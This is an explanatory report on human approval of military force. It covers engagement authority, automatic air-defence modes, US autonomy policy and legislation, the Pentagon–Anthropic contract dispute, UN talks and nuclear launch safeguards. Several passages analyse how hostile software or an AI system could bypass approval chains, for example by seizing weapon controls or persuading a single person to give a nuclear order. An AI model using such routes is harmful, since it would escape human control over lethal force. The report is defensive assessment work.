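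The sequence may take days for a building and a few minutes for a moving truck. To save time, commanders delegate engagement authority in advance to more junior officers, with conditions. A howitzer unit may have permission to fire anywhere beyond a certain line without asking again. The commander of a small drone team may approve a strike in seconds while watching the same video as the pilot.

In the warehouse example, the pilot receives permission as words over the radio or on a screen, then sets the switches and presses the release button. A pilot would normally wait for permission, but a program that had taken over those controls would not need it, because none of the approvals physically unlocks the bomb. For conventional weapons, the approval chain therefore protects against hostile software only as well as the hand-operated steps that follow it. A howitzer has several such steps, while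 a strike drone in flight may have none.

### Approvals in self-defence

US rules of engagement give commanders the right and the duty to defend their units against a hostile act or a clear sign that one is imminent. Commanders don't need permission from a higher headquarters to do this, because a unit under attack doesn't have time to wait for it.

The table compares the attack on the warehouse with a ship's defence against an incoming missile.

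| Step | Planned attack on the warehouse | Self-defence against a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Must permit this kind of target in this area | Permit self-defence at all times |
| Identification | Analysts compare several sources | The crew or a computer judges the object's speed, course and behaviour |
| Civilian harm | Planners make a formal estimate | Nobody makes a formal estimate, but the crew may use only the force that the threat requires |
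| Legal advice | A lawyer reviews the attack | The crew rely on training and standing orders |
| Engagement authority | A named commander approves this attack | The commander on the spot decides, or has already decided by switching on an automatic mode |

Air-defence units often receive a general permission that covers many possible targets. Under "weapons hold", an American unit may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", it may also fire at aircraft positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at any aircraft not positively identified as friendly. A crew following the rules could therefore fire at an unidentified airliner under "weapons free", but not under "weapons tight". A commander who changes the status changes the rules for every unidentified aircraft in the area without considering each one individually.

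When a Patriot crew switches its battery to automatic mode, it approves future attacks as a group, before knowing what will appear on the radar. Software that controlled the battery's data then would not need to obtain, forge or bypass an approval, because the crew would already have given one.

Self-defence can also go wrong when the crew remain involved. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet that the battery's computer had classified as an incoming missile, killing both airmen. The crew had the authority to fire and believed they were under attack.

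The assessor should therefore record who approves planned attacks and who approves defensive fire for each weapon. Approval of defensive fire matters more for a Patriot battery or a warship than for a howitzer, because air-defence crews mainly prepare for attacks that leave no time to ask for approval.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

While rules of engagement and targeting procedures govern individual attacks, Directive 3000.09, the US policy whose definitions of autonomy appeared earlier, governs which weapons the armed forces may develop and field. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

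The directive doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate. In a paper for the UN talks in 2018, the US government said the right amount may differ between weapons, missions and functions of the same weapon. It also distinguished judgment from manual control. On this view, a commander exercises judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, even if nobody approves its individual targets.

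The directive requires testing to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator.

Most autonomous weapons must also pass two senior reviews. Before formal development begins, the project needs approval from the Pentagon's head of policy, its head of research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's second-highest military officer). They consider whether the design allows enough human judgment, how it could fail, how developers will test it, and whether a preliminary legal review found any problems. The group reviews the weapon again before it enters service, with the head of acquisition replacing the head of research and engineering. By then the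 developers should have test results, and the armed forces should have finished the training material, operating procedures and full legal review.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from these reviews. The examples in the table do not come from the directive.

| Example | Senior reviews | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft | Exempt | It is semi-autonomous and has no mode in which it selects its own targets |
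| A ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles while sailors watch | Exempt | It defends a crewed ship against objects under an operator's supervision |
| A supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from drones | Exempt | It defends a deployed uncrewed vehicle against objects |
| An automatic jammer that selects enemy radars | Exempt | It uses non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |
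| An American equivalent of the Harpy | Required | It selects and destroys targets without an operator's supervision |

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on the weapon's design as well as how its crew uses it. A drone with a mode for selecting its own targets needs the reviews even if its users promise to keep that mode off. This partly addresses the difference between what a weapon is designed to do and how it is normally used, but the armed forces still have to classify the drone honestly.

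The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets no public test for urgency. The Pentagon doesn't publish a list of the weapons it has reviewed or the waivers it has granted, so an outsider can't tell how strict the reviews are. A 2024 law requires the defence secretary to report to Congress each year, until 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

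The Pentagon's 2023 directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. The automatic modes of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot would violate such a requirement. Many people still believe that US policy requires a human in the loop, and the Pentagon has encouraged the belief. In mid-2026 a defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive doesn't use the phrase "in the loop".

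The same official said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, which is closer to the actual policy. But a commander can be responsible for a weapon without having approved what it hit, just as a ship's captain is responsible for a collision that happened while he was asleep. An assessor therefore can't infer from "a human is responsible" that a human must act before the weapon fires.

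### The argument over "appropriate" judgment

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, considers the directive far too weak. In its 2023 review of the new text, it objected to "appropriate" human judgment and called for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. It argues that judgment can end with the decision to launch, while control requires people to understand what the weapon is doing and be able to influence it. It also objects that the directive is only a policy. A later defence secretary can rewrite it, the deputy secretary can waive the reviews, and it does not bind other countries.

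Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 update as a Pentagon official under President Biden, told NOTUS that it was meant to adapt to new technologies. He was not very worried about another revision, because he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have a strong interest in reliability, since a weapon that picks the wrong target may kill their own troops.

The case for flexible wording is strongest for defensive weapons. If a person had to approve each target, a ship's last-ditch gun would be nearly useless against a missile a few seconds away. But that doesn't justify the same flexibility for a drone that searches a town for vehicles. A rule could require approval for each target except in defence against missiles, much as the directive already exempts such weapons from its senior reviews.

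Horowitz partly agrees with the critics about the limits of policy. He says Congress could help by passing a law that puts humans at the centre of decisions to use force. A law would be harder to reverse than a directive and would also apply to the defence secretary.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

In the memorandum NSPM-11, President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 by 3 September, but no updated version appears to have been published by early December. An assessor should check the Pentagon's official list of directives before relying on the 2023 text, because news coverage is not a complete record of the department's policy. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

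NSPM-11 gives few details about what the new version will contain. According to the White House text, the update must ensure that the armed forces adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum doesn't mention the two senior reviews or "appropriate levels of human judgment". It requires AI to be "controllable", and defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. A weapon would probably meet that definition if a person could watch it and stop it, even if no one approved any of its targets.

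Some of the new rules may be secret, because NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, accused the administration of supporting civil liberties in words only. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS he feared that the Pentagon would change its policy too quickly, and wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the Pentagon would consider in the revision. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, thought any policy might be outdated within six months. His point supports the annual reviews that NSPM-11 requires, but frequent revision also makes it easier to weaken a safeguard without much debate.

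Meanwhile, Hegseth has tried to shorten other approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memo he signed on 28 September on weapons that defend against drones. Lawyers should complete their review of these weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a significant change creates new risk. Officials who reject a request to use one of these systems must give a signed explanation, and commanders must weigh the danger of delay as well as the danger of using the weapon.

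The memo doesn't change the rules on when soldiers may fire these weapons. But a fast approval for fielding affects every later use, because a soldier in combat can't repeat the tests that reviewers skipped. Avoiding duplicate work may save time with little added risk. A 10-day limit is riskier if the weapon is new and the lawyers have to rely on the developer's account of how it selects targets.

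### The 2027 defence act

Congress could turn parts of the directive into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version with detailed rules on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text, which largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted it.

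The Senate text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements that testers could check. Human operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and switch to manual control if something fails. The weapon must give them enough data to monitor it and must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also write the directive's review process into law and create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A separate clause would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

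These rules would not require a human in the loop either. A Patriot battery in automatic mode could comply because its crew can watch it and stop it, but a drone like the Harpy might not, since nobody can intervene after launch. Still, the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Enforcement could be difficult. The bill relies on DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, to make sure the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. NOTUS also points out that the bill doesn't specify what human judgment would involve when AI helps plan an attack. The register of incidents may be the bill's most useful part, because no comparable public evidence exists on how often these weapons fail to work as intended.

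The House and Senate bills had different fortunes in 2026:

| | House bill (H.R. 8800) | Senate bill (S. 4784) |
|---|---|---|
| Committee vote | 44–12 | 18–9 |
| Vote in the full chamber | Passed 216–212 on 22 July | A motion to begin debate failed on 14 July, with 50 votes for and 46 against; it needed 60 |
| New command for robotic and autonomous systems | Not included | Included |

*Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports the votes. Its examples of unresolved differences include the new command and limits on share buybacks by defence companies, but not the Senate's rules on human judgment. This omission doesn't show that the House has accepted those rules, and they could still be dropped from the compromise that staff of the two committees were negotiating in November.

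*Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (Jewish Insider, 2026) reports that negotiators were in the final stages by early December, and that lawmakers expected to attach the act to a bill to keep the government open after 11 December. The main public dispute was over money for the war with Iran. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* (Richman, 2026) reports that Senate majority leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a combined bill on 3 December. He had not yet released its text.

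If Congress doesn't pass a final act before 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections and would write the next versions. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so rules like those he proposed would probably return. They would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

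Companies that supply AI can also limit its use through their contracts. In February 2026 this led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms of use excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

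Anthropic argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might become important for national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to use Claude for either purpose, but that a private company should not decide how the armed forces conduct lawful operations. Elected leaders and military commanders, not suppliers, answer for those operations. Officials also worried that a commander might lose access to a tool during a crisis because the supplier interpreted its terms differently.

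When Anthropic refused to drop the two exclusions, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers whose products could expose military systems to sabotage or spying. Anthropic went to court, but by the start of October a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline on C4ISRNET, a defence news site. The government may be entitled to exclude a supplier even if the supplier is right about the reliability of its models.

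Both sides said they didn't want Claude to run fully autonomous weapons at the time, so they mainly disagreed about who should have the power to forbid it. Anthropic's exclusion was stricter than US policy, since Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons that pass the required reviews. A contract that permits all lawful purposes therefore relies on those reviews and on commanders for protection.

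The Pentagon's argument that commanders are accountable is strong, because nobody elected Anthropic. But a supplier knows more than most buyers about how its model fails, and the Pentagon's reviewers need that information. Anthropic could supply it without having a veto, if the reviewers would listen and had the authority to stop a project.

NSPM-11 later made the Pentagon's position general policy without naming Anthropic. Agencies must use contracts or other means to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that soldiers depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

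The clause removes the supplier's ability to alter a military system remotely, which an intruder in the supplier's network might otherwise use to reach the weapon. The supplier also loses a way to stop a dangerous model after delivery, so the armed forces would need their own people and equipment to detect the problem and switch the model off.

NOTUS describes reports that Claude helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. If people chose and approved the targets, Claude was not part of an autonomous weapon, and the contractual limit on fully autonomous weapons would not have covered this use. An error in Claude's suggestions could still have led to a strike on the wrong building.

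### British, Chinese and Russian policy

British policy resembles the American one. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like "appropriate" in the US directive, "context-appropriate" allows the amount of involvement to vary. Britain also said it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. Yet Royal Navy ships carry Phalanx, which can select and shoot at targets automatically. Britain's statement can be true only if "fully autonomous" means used with no human involvement at all, which is narrower than the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

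In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It also proposed a very narrow definition of these weapons, which required several features together, including no human involvement throughout the weapon's operation, no way to stop it, and an ability to learn that could take it beyond what people expected. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. A drone with an off switch would fall outside the definition, even if nobody ever used the switch. In 2022 China suggested dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should ban, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate.

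Russia has argued that the existing law of war is sufficient and that each state should decide how to keep weapons under human control. It voted against UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. Its policy would allow a weapon like the V2U drone as long as Russia considered its use lawful.

None of these policies, as published, requires a person to approve every target. They also describe intentions more than practice. Outsiders can learn something about American practice from audits and congressional hearings, and about British practice from parliamentary inquiries. China and Russia publish much less, so anyone assessing their weapons has to rely more on captured equipment and observed attacks.

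### The 2026 UN talks

Countries tried to agree on common rules at a UN conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, says they wanted to finish the negotiations within one year.

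The proposal failed after an all-night session. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The *Guardian* account blames Russia more. All the accounts list Russia as an opponent, but they don't show whether the proposal would have passed if Russia alone had changed its mind.

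The countries agreed instead to spend two years developing an "instrument", a deliberately vague word for an agreement that may or may not be binding. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference's Swiss president said the work would clarify which weapons countries could ban and which they could regulate. A group of government experts is to recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol.

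UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But the agreement fell well short of the UN secretary-general's goal of finishing a treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrictions on the rest.

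In a committee of the UN General Assembly in October, 163 states supported a call for negotiations. The Assembly decides by majority, so no single country could block it from starting talks. But a resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons might stay out. The treaty could still influence them by making such weapons harder to export or to use alongside allies.

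No treaty dedicated to autonomous weapons will exist before 2028 unless states start separate negotiations. The general law of war, including the ban on deliberately attacking civilians and the rule against excessive harm, already applies to these weapons. But it doesn't explicitly require a person to approve each attack.

### How far the Pentagon follows its own guidelines

Written rules protect people only if the armed forces follow them, and there is little public evidence about whether they do. In October 2026 GAO, the congressional watchdog, published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools to identify targets automatically, process surveillance data and help commanders make tactical decisions. GAO surveyed one official from each project. National Public Radio covered the review in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, carried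 by KJZZ.

The review compared the projects with six principles for responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo. They cover matters such as department-wide oversight, verification and monitoring of systems in use. Most of the officials said their teams had taken at least the first steps towards following them, but some of their answers pointed to gaps:

| Answer | Officials out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the system in operations | 6 |
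| The project's requirements were not aligned with the principles | 4 |
| The official didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

A team that looks for risks should find some, so the first answer is not necessarily bad news, and the other four officials' projects aren't necessarily safer. The third answer is more worrying for human approval, because an operator can't sensibly trust a target-recognition tool if nobody checks whether it still works after the enemy changes its camouflage.

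GAO's sample is too small to describe the Pentagon as a whole. It covered ten of more than 300 AI projects, or about 3%. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with anything from about 12% to 74% of all projects, at the 95% confidence level. The answers also came from officials describing their own work, and some projects were at an early stage, when teams may not yet have planned how to monitor the finished system.

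The 2021 principles are weaker than Directive 3000.09. Alissa Czyz, who led GAO's review, described them as a memo that the department had signalled people should follow, not a formal instruction. An official who ignored a principle might therefore have broken no binding rule. A project could also follow all six and still lack a reliable way for a person to stop it. GAO didn't test whether commanders approved attacks properly or whether weapons had passed the directive's senior reviews.

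Staffing may explain some of the gaps. Officials told GAO that better access to experts would help them apply the principles. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division that helps with this training, but only three were filled in February 2026, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage and clarify what its AI oversight body should do and when it should meet. The Pentagon agreed, but by 22 October it had not made the changes.

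In a January speech at SpaceX, Hegseth said that moving too slowly on military AI was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't behave entirely as intended. Commanders can still apply strict rules of engagement to a weapon that its developers rushed. But their approval will be only as well informed as the testing allows, and they may not know which tests the developers skipped.

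## Checking how nuclear weapons are kept under human authority

American nuclear weapons have stricter controls than conventional ones. The crews of long-range missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers need a code from outside before they can use their weapons, so the equipment itself enforces part of the approval process. The Minuteman III missile therefore has many more barriers than the other four examples. Most of these barriers help confirm that an order really came from the president, but do much less to ensure that the order is sensible.

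### Always and never

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook, states that a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never at any other time. American nuclear specialists call this the "always/never rule".

Locks and extra approvals make unauthorised use less likely, but they can also block an authorised order, for example if an attack has cut the link that carries the unlock code. Governments can avoid that problem by letting junior commanders decide for themselves whether to use the weapons. In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) argues that states which do this early in a crisis make an unintended nuclear war more likely, even if neither side crosses the other's declared red lines.

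The United States once gave much more weight to "always". In the late 1940s its bomber command expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war, but by 1957 it planned on two hours, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history of American launch authority. From 1957 to 1968, standing orders also provided for an "automatic" full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the country. "Automatic" meant that commanders already had their instructions, not that a machine would launch the weapons.

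At a meeting on these orders in October 1968, all of President Johnson's advisers present recommended significant changes, and he cut the orders back. Later presidents withdrew the remaining delegated powers. The last formal delegation appears to have ended in 1992, but until 1997 some missile submarines could still technically launch if they lost contact with the national leadership. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually concluded that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Faster missiles and better communications also made it easier to return the decision to the president.

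### What each safeguard is for

Authentication is proof that an order comes from someone entitled to give it and that nobody has altered it. The president has to prove his identity to a command centre, and the launch crews then check the order against material kept in locked safes. This protects against impostors and forged messages, but crews can't use it to judge whether the president has good reasons or accurate information.

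The two-person rule guards against a single disloyal, disturbed or careless individual. Whenever anyone has access to an American nuclear weapon, at least two people must be present, and each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Beforehand, the armed forces interview each person and investigate their background, health and work record, and they repeat the evaluation periodically. The rule works less well if both people make the same mistake or trust the same false record.

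A permissive action link is a lock built into or attached to a nuclear weapon that prevents its use until someone supplies the correct code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons stationed in Europe, where officials feared that someone might seize or misuse them. Long-range missiles and bombers have a similar control in the wider weapon system. In both cases, the people who hold the weapon lack something they need to use it, which would hinder a rogue officer or an intruder in their computers.

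Other devices keep a weapon inert in an accident. Engineers put the parts needed for a nuclear explosion behind a barrier that keeps out lightning and stray electricity. Energy can pass through only when two independent switches allow it. One requires a signal that a person must enter because the weapon doesn't store it, and the other usually responds to the expected flight path. In a severe fire, certain parts fail before the barrier does, so the weapon can't detonate.

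The limits for accidents are far stricter than those for conventional fuzes. Before a warhead receives the signals that prepare it for use, the chance of an unintended nuclear explosion may be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions. In an accident, the limit is one in a million. The United States has nearly 4,000 nuclear weapons. If each just met the limit for normal conditions, the chance that any of them would explode by accident would be about

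4,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 4/1,000,000.

As with conventional fuzes, the figure rests on analysis and covers only accidents, not an order that arrives through the proper channel.

Not every warhead has every safeguard. For example, some do without a type of explosive that is much harder to set off by accident, because it is heavier and takes up more room. Some weapons destroy their own critical parts if they detect tampering, without waiting for human approval. Automation is less worrying here than in an air-defence battery, because a mistake would disable the weapon rather than launch it.

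### From the president to the crews

Suppose American satellites detect the heat of missiles rising from another country. The outline below follows Knight-Boyle's account of what would happen next.

| Step | Who acts | How they could stop or change a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Officers at the early-warning centres assess the data and report how confident they are | They can judge the alarm to be false |
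| Conference | Commanders and advisers describe the attack and the possible responses | They can recommend waiting or question an option |
| Decision | The president | He can order a strike, choose a smaller one or do nothing |
| Transmission | Officers at a command centre confirm the president's identity and send the order | They can ask questions, and must refuse an illegal order |
| Launch | Missile crews check the order and turn their launch switches together | They can refuse, but other crews may still launch |

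Each group of 50 Minuteman missiles has five crews of two officers. At least two crews must act to launch the missiles, so no crew can start a war by itself. The other three are a reserve in case an attack destroys some of the control centres. This also means that if three crews refused to act, the other two could still launch the missiles.

If all the underground centres were out of action, a crew aboard a command aircraft could launch the missiles. People would still be involved, but an assessor can't treat the underground switches as the only way to launch them.

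The missiles could leave their silos about two minutes after the crews received the order. Submarines would need roughly 15 minutes to launch theirs. Nobody can recall or disarm either kind of missile in flight.

A program that gained control of a screen in one of these centres would therefore still need several people to act. Public sources describe no way for software to launch a Minuteman by itself, though much about the system is secret. The Congressional Research Service reports that, by some estimates, it consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Knight-Boyle expects the risk of cyberattack to grow as the armed forces replace old equipment, which was hard to attack partly because it had no internet connection.

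### A decision without a second person

The two-person rule requires two officers to act together to maintain a warhead or launch a missile, but the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Council adopted this policy of presidential authority in 1948, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024.

The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement, including the defence secretary's, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Neither Congress nor the armed forces can overrule him. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, may take part in the conference but isn't in the chain of command for a launch. President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* distinguishes disobedience from a formal veto, which no other official has.

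The law of war applies to nuclear weapons, so officers must refuse an illegal order to use them. The Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultations and a changed order than to a refusal. Kehler says that if the president had called with no crisis under way, he would have asked what was happening and why they were discussing nuclear weapons. There would be time to ask, because no missiles would be on their way.

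This testimony is valuable because it comes from someone who held the post, but it describes how he would have behaved, not a barrier the system imposes. Another commander might ask fewer questions. Knight-Boyle cites polling in which 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the arrangement.

Defenders of the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike point to the speed of a missile attack. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and those from a submarine near the coast in half that time. Allowing for detection, communication and launch, analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, which is too short for a vote in Congress. The argument is weaker if the United States is considering using nuclear weapons first, because no incoming attack limits the time to decide. Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would restrict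 such first use.

Past reforms aimed to stop rogue commanders and mistakes by crews, while current proposals focus on preventing an unwise first strike by the president, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*. The record of past presidents is somewhat reassuring. CSIS's *A Sobering Duty*, which studied each president's experience, found that most were horrified when they saw the plans for nuclear war and tried to avoid using the weapons.

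Giving one person sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons has a mixed effect on the risk from hostile software. Forging an order from a general would achieve little, because no general has the power to give one. But an AI system trying to obtain a real order would have to persuade only one person.

### British submarines and Russia's Perimeter

Other nuclear-armed states have settled the conflict between "always" and "never" differently, although most publish far less about it than the United States.

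Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on four submarines, at least one of which is always on patrol. The prime minister authorises their use. Each new prime minister writes a letter by hand to the submarine commanders, with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the British government. The letter stays sealed in a safe on board, and the navy destroys it unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

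According to public accounts, British crews don't need a code from shore to unlock their missiles, so a submarine could retaliate even if no one on land were left to send one. Britain therefore relies more on the discipline of its crews than the United States does. The lack of a code doesn't make the missiles easy for a computer to launch, because several people on the submarine still have to check the order and act together.

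The Soviet Union used more automation to address the same problem. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985 and is often called "Dead Hand", was meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. The leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the high command, special rockets could take off and broadcast launch orders to the nuclear forces from the air.

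Accounts differ on whether anyone has to approve that last step. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter, said a small group of officers in a deep bunker made the final decision. He also said the Soviet leadership had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Other accounts describe a mode that needs no human approval once the leaders have switched the system on. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter still existed and was on duty, but Russia has not published a reliable description of the modern version.

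Yarynich's account deserves the most weight because he knew the system firsthand and described it in detail. But it describes the 1980s, and software may since have taken over some of the officers' work. If there is a fully automatic mode, switching it on would resemble putting a Patriot battery in automatic mode, but a sensor error would have far worse consequences.

Yarynich thought the system could also make war less likely. Leaders who know that retaliation is certain have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because they can wait. This is a serious argument for some form of assured retaliation, but the British letters show that such retaliation doesn't require removing people from the last step.

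### Three false warnings

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air-defence command in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on heightened alert, and fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers then checked the satellite and radar data directly and found no missiles. Someone had accidentally fed data from an exercise into the live warning system. The officers ended the alert within minutes.

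On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Ground radars later detected nothing. The satellite had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

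Petrov had no power to launch anything. His job was to tell others what the warning meant, and they might have concluded without him that it was a false alarm. But if he had reported a real attack, they would have been under enormous pressure, with only minutes to decide.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise off the coast of Norway and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crew. The alarm reached President Yeltsin, and his nuclear briefcase was activated before the rocket's path showed that it was no threat to Russia. Experts disagree about how close he came to considering a launch.

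People judged all three warnings correctly, but three cases are too few to show that they nearly always will. If officers misjudged 63% of such alarms, they would still get three in a row right about 5% of the time. Other false alarms have also passed without disaster, so the true error rate is probably much lower. But none of these false alarms came during a war between nuclear powers.

The details of these incidents are more useful than the number of them, because they show that the people involved always had some evidence apart from the original alarm. In 1979 officers could compare the warning on their screens with the sensor data. Petrov knew what a real attack ought to look like, and in 1995 the Russians had a few minutes to watch where the rocket went.

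### The flight from Minot

In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota were supposed to load a B-52 bomber with 12 cruise missiles without nuclear warheads, but six of the missiles had them. The aircraft stood on the tarmac overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Airmen there discovered the warheads hours after it landed, by which time they had been missing for about 36 hours without anyone knowing.

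Several people should have noticed the mistake, because crews were supposed to check the missiles in the storage building, before towing them, before loading them and before take-off. Some skipped the inspection, and others looked only at missiles without warheads. Air Force investigators blamed declining standards at both bases. The Air Force punished dozens of people. In 2008, its civilian and military heads lost their jobs after a second failure, the mistaken shipment of nuclear missile parts to Taiwan.

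The two-person rule had not helped, because the pairs of airmen at each stage assumed that those before them had done their work. The checks appeared independent, but they failed for the same reason. Such a common-cause failure can also defeat two safety features in a fuze.

The safeguards on firing were separate from the custody procedures. Nobody had authorised the use of the missiles, tried to arm them or supplied a code, and the devices that prevent an accidental explosion were still in place. The Minot incident is therefore strong evidence that custody procedures can fail, but only weak evidence about whether someone could launch an American nuclear weapon without permission. It is also a reason for assessors to check inspection results as well as the written rules.

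### Promises and laws on AI

Almost every government that has spoken on the subject wants people to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but few have accepted a legal obligation to ensure this.

| Commitment | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear policy review, 2022 | A human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision | Policy, which a later administration can change |
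| US–China statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | A political promise with no inspections |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | The Pentagon's AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the need for human action to carry out a presidential decision | A statement of policy in law, with no penalty |
| Senate committee's text for the 2027 defence act | No AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | None unless Congress passes it and it becomes law |
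| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI | Not binding |

President Biden and President Xi affirmed at a 2024 meeting in Lima, Peru, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries' leaders had done so jointly. Neither agreed to any way for the other to check, and software is hard to check anyway. An inspector can count missile silos in a satellite photograph, but can't see from outside whether a program or an officer gives the final approval.

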